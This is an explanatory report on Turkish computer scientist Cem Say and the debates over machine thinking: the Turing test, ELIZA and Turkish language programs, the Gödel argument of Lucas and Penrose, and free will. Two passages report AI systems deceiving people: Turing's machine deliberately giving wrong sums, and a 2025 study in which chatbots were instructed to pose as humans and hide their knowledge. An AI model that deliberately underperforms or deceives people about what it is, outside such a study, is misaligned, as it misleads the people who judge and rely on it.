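# A. C. Cem Say on Machine Thinking, Consciousness and the Turing Test

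## Cem Say, his Turkish audience and the question he addresses

Ahmet Celal Cem Say, born in Ankara in 1966, is a Turkish theoretical computer scientist and science writer. Since the early 1990s he has written and spoken in Turkish, largely for people outside his field, about artificial intelligence and whether a machine can think or be conscious. Much of the debate concerns three arguments. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its written conversation (the Turing test). Others have used Kurt Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths to argue against machine minds. John Searle imagined a person who answers in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language (the Chinese Room).

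### Research career

Say received his first degree in computer engineering from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 1987 and his doctorate there in 1992. On his university homepage, he notes that his dissertation, *Qualitative System Identification*, was the first from the department's doctoral programme. It was on qualitative reasoning, a branch of AI that predicts how physical systems behave without exact numbers. For example, given that the water in a tank rises while more flows in than out, a program might work out the tank's possible futures without a figure for either flow. Say's early research addressed the reverse problem of finding a model that would produce a system's observed behaviour.

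Qualitative simulators predict some futures that no real system could have, and this fault is hard to remove. In 2003 Say and Levent Akın published "Sound and complete qualitative simulation is impossible", which showed that no such program can list every possible future and also leave out every impossible one. By the end of that decade Say's publications had moved to the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what machines can compute with given resources. He has worked on quantum machines with very little memory, on how such small machines can check proofs, and more recently on the energy that a computation must use. His expertise therefore includes proofs that no program can do a certain job. This is relevant to the argument from Gödel, because its supporters take the theorem to show that no program can match a human mind.

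Say taught at Boğaziçi from 1992 and became a full professor in 2003. He left in 2026 and is now a professor of computer engineering at Kadir Has University, also in Istanbul.

### Writing for the public

His popular writing began almost as early as his academic career. The table lists his books for general readers and the articles whose titles relate most directly to machines and minds.

| Year | Work | Where it appeared |
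|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "Sen de mi şair oldun ey bilgisayar?" ("Have You Become a Poet Too, Computer?") | *Çağrı* |
| 1998 | "Akla doğru" ("Towards Reason") | *Cogito* |
| 2005 | "Gödel'in eksiklik teoremi" ("Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem") | *Matematik Dünyası* |
| 2012 | "Yapay zeka, doğal zeka ve özgürlük" ("Artificial Intelligence, Natural Intelligence and Freedom") | *Bilim ve Ütopya* |
| 2012 | "Yapay zeka ve Gödel teoremi" ("Artificial Intelligence and Gödel's Theorem") | The collection *Bilgisayar ve Beyin* |
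| 2018 | *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* ("Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions") | Bilim ve Gelecek Kitaplığı |
| 2020 | *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ* ("New World, New Web") | Destek Yayınları |
| 2021 | *En Hakiki Mürşit* ("The Truest Guide") | Doğan Kitap |
| 2023 | *Yapay Zekâya Giriş* ("Introduction to Artificial Intelligence"), with Sedat Yalçın and Bahadır Yıldız | Hisar Eğitim Vakfı Yayınları |

He also writes a weekly column in the newspaper *Oksijen*, contributes to *Herkese Bilim Teknoloji* ("Science and Technology for Everyone"), and has given several TEDx talks on AI and robots. He has often appeared on television as a guest commentator on science. In September 2022, for example, he discussed AI on Habertürk with the host Fatih Altaylı and two other computer scientists, Şeyda Ertekin and Deniz Yuret (Yuret, 2022, *Teke Tek Bilim Programı*).

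*50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* is Say's fullest treatment of AI for a general reader. It belongs to a series that covers each subject in fifty questions. The library record for *50 soruda yapay zeka* (2019) lists 184 pages, which leaves under four pages per question, even for arguments that philosophers have fought over for decades. The same record shows the book in its ninth printing in 2019, a year after it came out, which suggests a large audience. In *Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions*, a blog review, the art historian and engineer Şen (2023) told newcomers not to be afraid of the book, because Say starts from basic knowledge and tells the history of computer science with examples and the lives of scientists. Şen recommended it to students of the history of science and hoped it would be translated into other languages, though one admiring review is thin evidence about the book's audience.

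In January 2019 the Chamber of Computer Engineers and the magazine *Bilim ve Gelecek* held a public talk by Say, followed by a book signing. The opening speech, *Adil ve Demokratik Gelecek İçin Nasıl Bir Yapay Zekâ?* (Ulusaler, 2019), quoted the answer to question 44 in his book. Say wrote there that some people fear AI will one day rise up and crush humanity, but he finds it more realistic that people will use AI as an unprecedented tool for crushing other people. In his view, defending democracy and opposing exploitation will remain a duty. The danger he considers more realistic does not depend on machines having minds, because a surveillance system can serve an oppressive government without feeling or understanding anything.

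Two of the three books that followed place AI in a wider context. *En Hakiki Mürşit* tells the story of science from astronomy to AI and warns about anti-science beliefs and attacks on academic autonomy, according to Boğaziçi University's *Cem Say's popular science book "En Hakiki Mürşit"*. *Yapay Zekâya Giriş*, which Say wrote with two teachers from Hisar Schools, is a textbook for anyone with a high-school education. It covers the connections between AI and the human mind, along with techniques such as machine learning and search (finding a route through the possible states of a problem), according to Boğaziçi University's *Cem Say's New AI Textbook for High Schools*.

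### Behaviour, understanding and consciousness

"Can machines think?" runs together at least three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

One question is about behaviour. Can a machine do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or holding a conversation? Anyone can test this by setting the task and marking the result, and machines now outperform people at many such tasks.

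Another question is whether a machine thinks or understands. A pocket calculator gives the right sum, but nobody supposes that it understands what a number is. A machine that gives far better answers may differ from the calculator only in degree, or its answers may at some point come from real understanding. Grading more answers will not settle this unless everyone already agrees that understanding consists only of giving good answers.

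The last is about consciousness (*bilinç*), which means having experiences, in the sense that a toothache feels like something to the person who has it. Experience and clever behaviour can each occur with little of the other. A newborn baby can be in real pain while able to do very little, and a practised driver can get home through traffic with almost no awareness of the road.

When we hear an adult talk sensibly, we take understanding and experience for granted, because in adult humans the three mostly occur together. With a machine, the step from sensible talk to understanding and the step to experience each need a separate argument. Two talks at the Congist'24 conference in December 2024 show how Turkish academics now divide these questions. *Anlayan Bir Yapay Zeka Olanaklı mı?* (2024) ("Is an AI That Understands Possible?") started from the premise that deep-learning models surpass human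 performance in many fields, and addressed whether they understand anything they do. *Yapay Zeka ve Bilinç* (2024) ("AI and Consciousness"), given the following day, dealt with whether AI could be conscious.

The separation is not complete, though. The first of those talks used the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness to examine the claim that AI lacks both consciousness and meaning. On Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a further thought about being in it. The theory therefore allows for thoughts that are not conscious, and so for a machine that thinks without experiencing anything. Other philosophers hold that nothing can really mean anything to a being with no experience, so on their view a machine could not understand without being conscious.

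Ulusaler's speech shows how quickly a general audience moves from questions about behaviour to questions about inner life. One of the afternoon's questions was whether AI would have a conscience (*vicdan*), which Ulusaler introduced with the saying that the hard part is living with one's decisions, not making them. A program can already make decisions, but living with them seems to require somebody who can feel regret.

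The three famous arguments address different parts of this question. The Turing test concerns whether we can infer thinking from behaviour. The argument from Gödel, if it worked, would show that human minds can do something no machine can, so it is partly about ability. According to the Chinese Room argument, a machine could behave as if it understood without actually understanding.

### Strong and weak AI

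Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980 to separate two claims. Weak AI (*zayıf yapay zekâ*) is the claim only that computers can simulate thinking or help to study it, as a computer model of a storm helps a meteorologist. Strong AI (*güçlü yapay zekâ*) is the claim that a computer running the right program has a mind. This claim is based on computationalism, which *Objections to the Turing Test from Artificial Intelligence Studies* describes with the common image of the brain as the hardware and the mind as the program.

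Strong AI in this sense is a claim about programs. If it is true, the material of the machine, whether silicon or nerve cells, makes no difference so long as the right program runs. A person can therefore reject strong AI without holding that only living things can have minds. Searle thought that the brain is itself a machine and that another machine with the same causal powers could think too, but he denied that running a program could be enough.

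Many writers now use "strong AI" in a different sense, to mean AI that matches human ability in all areas, also called artificial general intelligence (in Turkish, *yapay genel zekâ*). A 2025 article in Bilim ve Teknik, the popular magazine of Turkey's research council TÜBİTAK, contrasted this with "narrow" AI, which specialises in particular tasks such as recognising images. General AI would be able to learn and apply knowledge over as wide a range as a person does. The meaning of "weak AI" has shifted too, and the term often just means narrow AI.

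The two senses of "strong AI" are different claims, and either could be true without the other. If a machine could do every job a person can do, it would be strong AI in the ability sense, but Searle could still deny that it understood anything. If the right program gave a computer the mental life of a mouse, strong AI in Searle's sense would be true, even though the machine would be nowhere near human ability. Each new feat by a machine is evidence for the ability claim, but a follower of Searle can accept all of them and still deny that the machine has a mind. When a Turkish interviewer asks a guest whether *güçlü yapay zekâ* is possible, the answer is hard to interpret until one knows which claim the guest means. It is safest to keep "strong AI" for Searle's claim and to call the other human-level AI.

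### The question in Turkey before Say

Turkish newspapers took up thinking machines long before Say did. In *Yapay Zekânın Doğuşu ve Altın Çağında Türkiye Cumhuriyeti’nde Düşünen Makinelere Yönelik Algı*, a history of Turkish attitudes up to 1974, Öz (2026) found a single article from 1930, about armies of self-moving machines, and then nothing until 1950. That year the newspaper *Akşam* promised a "machine man" that would see, hear, remember and talk. During the 1950s the usual term was "electronic brain", and a common worry was jobs. *Milliyet* reported in 1955 that in Britain five people with such a machine were doing the work of 2,000 clerks. In May 1958 the same paper announced the first electronic brain in Turkey, at Robert College in Istanbul, and said it had the human brain's ability to solve problems.

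The earliest careful Turkish treatment of the question that Öz records is a public lecture the mathematician Cahit Arf gave in the eastern city of Erzurum in 1958. The newly opened Atatürk University printed it the following year as *Makine Düşünebilir Mi ve Nasıl Düşünebilir?* ("Can a Machine Think, and How Can It Think?"). Arf (1959) mainly wanted to persuade his audience that common sense and patience were enough to understand such machines. He took varied response to be the visible sign of thinking, as when a person answers different words with different words. By that measure, even an alarm clock thinks a little, since it rings at four if someone sets it to four.

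Arf expected the audience to call this a mere reflex, so he described a machine that does schoolroom reasoning. The problem is to find how many rabbits are in a coop of hens and rabbits with 510 heads and 1,420 feet. A good pupil gives every head two feet, which uses 1,020, and then hands out the remaining 400 in pairs. This gives 200 rabbits and 310 hens. Arf's machine does the same with turnstiles and balls, 510 for the heads and 710 for the pairs of feet. It releases one of each at a time until the heads run out, and the 200 balls left over turn a counter for rabbits. Arf argued that if the pupil earns a good mark for reasoning, the machine should get one too. A second device, with a battery, switches and ten lamps, divides an inheritance between two brothers by ruling out every outcome that does not fit the answers to a few yes-or-no questions.

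Arf did not think that either machine would satisfy anyone, because each one only repeats a solution that its builder has already found. A machine with ten thousand such solutions would be no nearer to a brain. The human brain differs in that it adapts to situations it has not met before. Arf then sketched how a machine might do the same, with a memory, a control unit and logic circuits that work on strings of 0s and 1s. He pointed out that 0s and 1s can encode every letter of the alphabet, so the language of such a machine could be at least as rich as ours.

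All of that concerns behaviour, but Arf also raised understanding, through a story from his military service. Some conscripts who had arrived unable to read understood how the guns worked better than certain officer candidates with degrees. Arf thought the graduates had learned by rote and were using words that had lost their content, much like the machines he was about to describe. He thus credited machines with a kind of thinking and, in the same lecture, used them as his example of thinking without understanding. He did not remark on this tension, on which Searle later built an argument.

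At the end Arf came close to the question of consciousness. He suggested that the real difference between brain and machine is that a person can make aesthetic judgements and feels free to do a task or leave it, and that neither of these follows fixed rules. Events inside the atom are not fully determined either, so a machine that used a few atoms in the right way might one day declare that it did not find a certain piece of music beautiful. Arf doubted that this would happen even after many years, and thought it might never happen. Chatbots can now write such a verdict on request without Arf's atomic device, so his doubt was wrong as a forecast about behaviour. Whether anything in the machine dislikes the music is as hard to settle as it was in 1958. Indeterminacy does not seem to be what is missing, since a machine that picked its verdicts at random would not be exercising taste.

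## Programs that converse and the Turing test

Arf treated varied replies to varied words as the visible sign of thinking. Eight years before Arf's lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing had built a test on a similar idea. Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and then dropped it. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question. Turing thought that absurd and proposed a game instead.

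### Turing's game

In the first version of Turing's test, an interrogator tries to work out which of two people in another room, a man and a woman, is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, though the man can claim to be doing that too. They communicate only in typed messages so that their voices don't reveal the answer. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

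Typing also keeps looks and physical skill out of the contest, but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

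Further on, the woman disappears from the game and the machine plays against a man. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman point out in *Turing Test*, their survey of the first fifty years of debate, that Turing never said which version he meant. They see a purpose in the odd first version, where the man and the machine both pretend to be something they are not, so the interrogator compares two impostors on equal terms. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and must say which is the person, so only the machine has to pretend.

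Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play well. Failing the test therefore shows little. Turing thought passing would show more, because the interrogator can follow up any answer, as an examiner does in an oral examination to tell candidates who understand from those who have learned by rote.

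Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. That capacity is some 6,000 times what the Manchester computer of his day could hold. He also believed that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

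In the modern version of the game, a machine passes when interrogators do no better than they would by tossing a coin. This is a stricter standard than the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, which a machine would fulfil by fooling three interrogators in ten.

### ELIZA and Turkish suffixes

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that could keep up a conversation. Its best-known version imitates a psychotherapist. If someone types "My mother doesn't understand me," the program matches the sentence to a pattern on its list, such as "my ... doesn't ...". It takes the words that fill the gaps, swaps the pronouns so that "me" becomes "you", and inserts the result into a ready-made question to produce "Why doesn't your mother understand you?" If no pattern fits, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on." The program has no representation of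 what a mother is, and it would process a complaint about a toaster in the same way.

Say brought this technique to Turkish early in his career. He lists among his conference papers "ELIZA speaks Turkish: A conversation program for an agglutinative language", a one-page paper written with Çiğdem Aytekin and Erkut Akçok for a 1994 symposium in Ankara. (Agglutinative languages build words by adding suffix after suffix.) The same year he presented "Türkçe 'anlayan' programlar" ("Programs That 'Understand' Turkish") at the Bilişim '94 conference in Istanbul. In 1993 he had written his one-page *Çağrı* article on computer poetry and, with İlan Berker, a crossword generator for Turkish. The texts of the two 1994 papers and the poetry article were not available, so this report does not cover how the Turkish ELIZA worked or what Say thought of computer verse.

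Turkish grammar poses a difficulty for any Turkish ELIZA. In an example not taken from the 1994 paper, a user types "Annem beni anlamıyor" ("My mother doesn't understand me"), and a suitable reply is "Anneniz sizi neden anlamıyor?" ("Why doesn't your mother understand you?"). In English, the program only has to replace the word "my" with "your". In Turkish, "my" is the final *-m* of *annem*, so the program has to change the word's ending to get *anneniz*.

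A program cannot change "my" to "your" in Turkish just by replacing every final *-m* with *-niz*. The vowels of a suffix depend on the last vowel before it (vowel harmony), so *babam* (my father) becomes *babanız* and *okulum* (my school) becomes *okulunuz*. Other suffixes may follow the one that needs changing. For example, "my mother" as the object of a verb is *annemi*, which must become *annenizi*. Some words also end in *m* without having the suffix. *Adam* can mean either "man" or "my island" (from *ada*), so a program that didn't distinguish the two would respond to "Adam beni anlamıyor" ("The man doesn't understand me") by asking why the user's island doesn't understand them.

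Word order also causes trouble. "Beni annem anlamıyor" and "Annem anlamıyor beni" are both correct Turkish for the same complaint, with different emphasis, but a pattern with the mother first and the verb last will match neither. Pronouns are easier in Turkish. English "you" can be the subject or the object, so ELIZA has to guess whether to turn it into "I" or "me", whereas a Turkish ending shows which is right. Still, a Turkish ELIZA has to split words into their parts before its patterns are of much use, which requires a good part of a grammar.

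### A program that uses what it reads

Say, Çetinoğlu and two colleagues later built such a grammar. *A Natural Language Processing Infrastructure for Turkish* describes TOY, their free software platform with more than 29,000 word roots and 157 suffixes. TOY keeps track of vowels as it builds or analyses a word. When a word has two readings, it returns both, as with *yedi*, which means either "seven" or "ate".

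One student, Can Tekeli, used only the parts that deal with words to make what the paper calls an "ELIZA-like" program. It caricatured Fatih Terim, a famous football coach with a very distinctive way of speaking Turkish, and could answer the user in rhyme. Another student, Eda Bilsel, wrote a program that analyses the rhyme and metre of Turkish folk poems, a demanding exercise in Turkish high schools.

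Unlike ELIZA, TOYagent, a conversation program on the same platform, translates each sentence into a logical formula. "Ali çocuktur" ("Ali is a child") becomes *çocuk('Ali')*, a fact from which the program can draw conclusions. When the user makes a statement, TOYagent first tries to prove it from its stored facts and rules. If it succeeds, it replies that it already knows. If not, it tries to prove the opposite, and if that works, it replies that it does not think so. If it can prove neither, it stores the new fact and thanks the user. It handles yes-or-no questions with the same two attempts at proof, and answers "I do not know" when both fail.

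In one test the authors deleted the word *ana* ("mother") and then typed that every mother is beautiful. TOYagent asked what the word meant, and the user explained that a woman with a child is a mother. When told that Ayşe was a mother, the program answered that Ayşe was beautiful. When asked why, it gave the two facts that implied this. In another conversation the user typed that small children sleep for ten hours and that Kemal, a small child, fell asleep at 23:00. The program worked out that Kemal woke at 9:00, whereas ELIZA could only have turned the user's sentences back into questions.

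The same difference matters for arithmetic problems, the subject of Say's "Understanding arithmetic problems in Turkish" (2001, *International Journal of Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*). Its text was not available either, but a made-up example shows what such a program has to get right. Ali has five apples. If the next sentence is "Ali Ayşe'ye iki elma verdi", Ali gave Ayşe two and has three left. If it is "Ali'ye Ayşe iki elma verdi", Ayşe gave Ali two and he has seven. The names are in the same order, and only the ending that means "to" has moved. A program like ELIZA could respond to either sentence with a question about how the user feels about apples, but a program that solves the problem has to interpret the ending correctly to get the right number. Arf's machine with the turnstiles could also calculate, but a person had to read the problem first and build the machine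 to suit it.

The TOY paper puts "understanding" in quotation marks, as the 1994 title does. Say and colleagues described it as a computation that combines the sentence's formula with what the program has already stored, may change what is stored, and produces a suitable reply. They acknowledged that translating into logic has limits, since *çocuk('Ali')* is "just as opaque" to the computer as the original Turkish. In their view, meaning comes from links between concepts, as when a dictionary explains an unfamiliar word through familiar ones. They argued that a computer with a large enough copy of the network of concepts in a person's mind would respond to a sentence as that person does. This claim leaves open whether such a computer would experience anything.

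It is also a view about building programs, and the paper is not about the Turing test. Say's explanation of the test for general readers is more likely to be in *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* or his *Oksijen* columns. Their discussions of the test were not available, so his public view of what passing it would show, and whether ChatGPT changed that view, remain unknown here.

### The 2025 experiment

Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run the test with modern chatbots in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers delayed the programs' replies to imitate the time a person takes to read,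 think and type. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The plain instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The "persona" instructions added a character: a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly answers in fewer than five words. An older model, GPT-4o, had only the plain instructions. ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention, since guessing could also produce a result near 50%.

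The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the program for the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

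With the persona, GPT-4.5 did more than pass: interrogators chose it over the real person nearly three times in four. A later version of the study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, had nearly 500 participants and included a replication with 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Turing's forecast was less demanding, since it required only that interrogators be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Plain GPT-4.5 met it, as interrogators were right in 64 per cent of games, while ELIZA, at 77 per cent, missed by only seven points.

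Those seven points are a reason for caution about what the score measures. GPT-4o can write essays and solve problems that ELIZA cannot represent, yet it did no better. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving the model's reasoning. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. They resisted the idea that the models won by tricks, since a winning program has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That reply seems too strong. If interrogators treat slang and missing full stops as signs of a person, a program that uses them can beat a real person who writes carefully.

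Interrogators rarely held the sort of oral examination Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. In most games, nobody tested whether the program could draw conclusions from what it read, which is the ability Say and his colleagues had tried to build. TOYagent has a little of that ability but would fail the Turing test almost at once, because it thanks the user for every new fact in the same words and answers a strange one with a numbered menu. By the standard of the TOY paper, whether a program passes for human in five minutes of chat is weak evidence of whether it understands. Say and his colleagues did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their account.

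Harder questions would not necessarily help an interrogator now. Some of the most accurate verdicts in the experiment came from people who identified as human the player that did not know something. Modern models can often answer questions that their human competitors cannot, so they have to hide this ability to pass as human. The persona instructions told the model that it did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to, which serves the same purpose as the wrong sum in Turing's sample exchange.

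## Gödel's theorem, free will and the limits of machines

Kurt Gödel proved his theorem in 1931. J. R. Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist there, later used it to argue that the human mind is not a machine. In their view, a person can do some mathematics that no machine ever will. This limit would be permanent, whereas a machine that fails the Turing test this year may pass it next year.

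Say wrote about Gödel's theorem in *Matematik Dünyası* in 2005 and again in 2012 in "Yapay zeka ve Gödel teoremi", an eleven-page chapter in *Bilgisayar ve Beyin*, which Haluk Bingöl edited from meetings on the brain as an information-processing machine. Also in 2012, Say published an article on freedom, "Yapay zeka, doğal zeka ve özgürlük", in *Bilim ve Ütopya*. The account below does not draw on the two 2012 texts, so it omits Say's verdict on Lucas and Penrose and his view of free will.

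### A program that searches for a proof about itself

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, strict enough for a machine to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as given in the Turkish Academy of Sciences (TÜBA) lecture notes *Gödel'in Birinci Eksiklik Teoremi*, says that any consistent formal system that includes a few basic facts of arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable.

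Gödel's theorem covers only formal systems that meet its condition about arithmetic. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, has a complete set of axioms, as Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929. An Istanbul Technical University work, *Gödel'in eksiklik teoremleriyle yapay zeka sınırlarına kavramsal bir eleştiri*, is therefore too broad in crediting Gödel with showing that no formal system can be completed from within.

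Say's 2005 article proves Gödel's theorem using computer programs. The blogger who posted an English version, *proof of godels incompleteness theorem* (2008), describes it as a free translation with some modifications, so the details may not all be Say's. A program here is a numbered list of commands that a person could carry out with pencil and paper. A program that writes "Hello" on a sheet halts after one step, while one that copies a sheet and then goes back to the copying command never halts.

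The proof constructs a program, P, that first writes out its own complete text, followed by the words "program does not halt". It can do this because it contains a quotation of its own later commands, which it copies once with quotation marks and once without. P then runs through every possible string of characters in order, starting with the empty string, then A, B and so on to AA, and checks whether each is a proof, in some chosen formal system S, of the sentence it has written. If it finds one, it halts.

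So P halts only if S proves that P does not halt. If P did halt, S would have proved something false. Therefore, if everything S proves is true, P never halts. S cannot prove this, because P would find the proof and halt.

The translated article, which does not discuss minds, shows that a reader can see that the unprovable sentence is true only by assuming that everything S proves is true. Someone who doubted S would have no reason to believe that P runs for ever.

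Gödel's own sentence, usually called G, works in a similar way. For a system F, G is a sentence of arithmetic that F proves equivalent to "F does not prove G". The argument here requires only that F be consistent, not the stronger assumption that all of F's theorems are true.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

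1. Suppose that a person's mathematical ability is that of some machine. What the machine can prove is then what some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so the person is not a machine at all.

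*Gödel Teoreminin Yapay Zeka Üzerine Etkileri* (Gelgi, 2003), a survey of the debate for Turkish engineers, explains the intended scope of Lucas's argument. Lucas allowed that a machine might model any single part of the mind, and denied only that one machine could model all of it. Adding the Gödel sentence G to the machine's axioms does not escape the argument, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence.

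The weak point is the claim that the person can see that G is true. The person can show only that G is true *if F is consistent*. Suppose F proves G. That proof can be checked within F, so F also proves that F proves G. But G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G, so F proves that statement too. F then proves both a statement and its denial. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

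F can follow that reasoning too. TÜBA's *Gödel'in İkinci Eksiklik Teoremi* gives the derivation for any system that includes the standard (Peano) axioms of arithmetic. With Con(F) for the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency, and ⊢ for "proves", the result is:

F ⊢ Con(F) → G

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows at once. If F could prove Con(F), it could also prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

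The person has no advantage over the machine without knowing that F is consistent, where F captures everything that this person would ever accept as proved. That is a lot to know. Gottlob Frege, an extremely careful logician, published a system in 1893 whose axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Anyone who claimed to see that the Gödel sentence of Frege's system was true would have been wrong, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence".

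The lecturer in TÜBA's notes considers whether a brain scan could supply the missing knowledge, assuming for simplicity that the brain is deterministic. A scan on Monday might list every arithmetical sentence you accept that day. You could read the list and conclude that it is consistent, but that would be a new belief that Monday's list would not contain. No contradiction follows, and you have not outdone the system that describes you now.

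The lecturer imagines you in a sealed room where you can perceive only a number on a screen. The number encodes how you would respond to any number that might appear there, so it also determines what you will accept once you have read it. You now have a full description of your own arithmetical beliefs, but it is psychological evidence and shows only that you accept these sentences. If you reason that everything you accept must be true because you never accept anything without good grounds, you have accepted that your own system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it is then inconsistent. Setting a higher standard for acceptance does not help, because your confidence in your own reliability will not meet it. The lecturer takes the argument of Lucas and Penrose to be a lesson in humility.

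Two critics whom Gelgi summarises reached a similar view in 1995. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that our reasoning may be sound but that we can never be certain it is. Daryl McCullough accepted that people cannot fully formalise their own reasoning, but attributed this to a limit on what any reasoner can establish about itself. On that account, the theorem applies to both people and machines and gives neither an advantage.

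### Turing's reply and Penrose's defence

Turing had answered an earlier form of the argument, which he called "the mathematical objection", in his 1950 paper on the imitation game. He had shown in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts, so any machine playing the game will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. Turing granted this, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

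This reply seems right, and Say's own research offers a parallel. Say and Akın proved an impossibility theorem about qualitative simulators, but nobody would conclude from it that an engineer working by hand could do what those programs cannot.

Turing also noted that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine does. A person who exposes a machine's error has beaten only that machine. For any given machine, there may be people who are cleverer, and other machines cleverer than those people. To show that a mind is not a machine, a person would have to beat every machine, including whichever one matches the person's own reasoning, and the person cannot vouch for that machine's consistency.

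Penrose replied to critics at length in *Shadows of the Mind*. He agreed that mathematicians make mistakes, but said that they can find and correct them by shared standards, and that his argument concerns what those standards can establish in principle. He also held that nobody can rely on a system's rules as a method of proof while doubting that they lead to truths. Someone who trusts the rules of F should trust that F is consistent, and so should accept G. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any procedure they could *know* to be sound.

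This has some merit. TÜBA's notes explain that anyone who believes the Peano axioms should also accept every statement of the form "if the axioms prove A, then A is true". By a theorem of Martin Löb's, the axioms themselves prove such a statement only when they already prove A. So a person who trusts a system on reflection does accept statements it cannot prove. But this trust is itself part of the person's reasoning, so an F that captures all of that reasoning must already include it. The person is then in the same position with that larger system as in the sealed room.

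Penrose's conclusion also leaves open the possibility that the brain follows a procedure that nobody could know to be sound. Penrose thought this implausible, partly because natural selection would have had no reason to produce a procedure so good at abstract mathematics. He also argued that engineers who trained robots to be mathematicians would know the training methods and could in principle write down the system F that the robots followed. But the engineers could write F down without knowing that it is sound, just as the developers of a language model have every number in it but do not infer that whatever it asserts is true.

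In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved 377 open problems in fields including mathematical logic and theoretical computer science (Deniz, *Yapay zeka ileri seviye 377 matematik problemini çözdü*, 2026). The next month the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, which took six weeks according to Fayn's *Matematikçiler gelecekten endişeli* (2026). These results do not affect the strict argument of Lucas and Penrose, because it concerns only the Gödel sentence of the machine's own system, and proving other theorems does not prove that one. They do count against a looser claim often made with it, that finding deep mathematics takes insight that no computation can provide.

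The Riemann hypothesis also bears on Gelgi's claim, made in support of Penrose, that people have no halting problem. One can write a program that tests whole numbers one after another and halts only if it finds one that refutes the hypothesis. For 167 years nobody could prove whether that program would halt, and a machine helped to find the eventual answer.

### Freedom in programs and brains

In his 1970 book *The Freedom of the Will*, Lucas used the Gödel argument to defend free will. He reasoned that if the mind is not a machine, no mechanical account can settle in advance what a person will do. Without a successful Gödel argument, this defence fails, and one has to compare the program and the brain directly.

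An ordinary program in a given state, with a given input, always does the same thing. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the same is true of a brain. If they are not, some events in the brain may happen by chance, but a program can also use chance, by reading a cheap device that detects radioactive decay. Gelgi argues that the mind's operations cannot be transferred to a computer because all computers are deterministic and the mind is not, but adding such a device to a computer removes that difference.

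It is also unclear whether chance would make anyone freer. If the decay of an atom in your brain determines whether you order tea or coffee, the choice is no more yours than if the laws of physics had fixed it at the Big Bang.

Perhaps freedom lies in being unpredictable. People do surprise those who know them well, but a program can also be unpredictable, even when it is fully determined. A few written commands determine everything Say's program P does, yet the system S cannot prove the simplest fact about its future, that it will never halt.

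Philosophers disagree about what freedom requires. Compatibilists hold that a person acts freely when the action comes from that person's own wishes and reasoning, without compulsion, even if physical law determined it. By this standard, a program can follow rules and still qualify as free, depending on how it makes decisions. A route planner that avoids a closed road responds to a reason, but unlike a traveller, it cannot judge whether the trip is worth making. This difference in ability is large, though a more capable program might narrow it.

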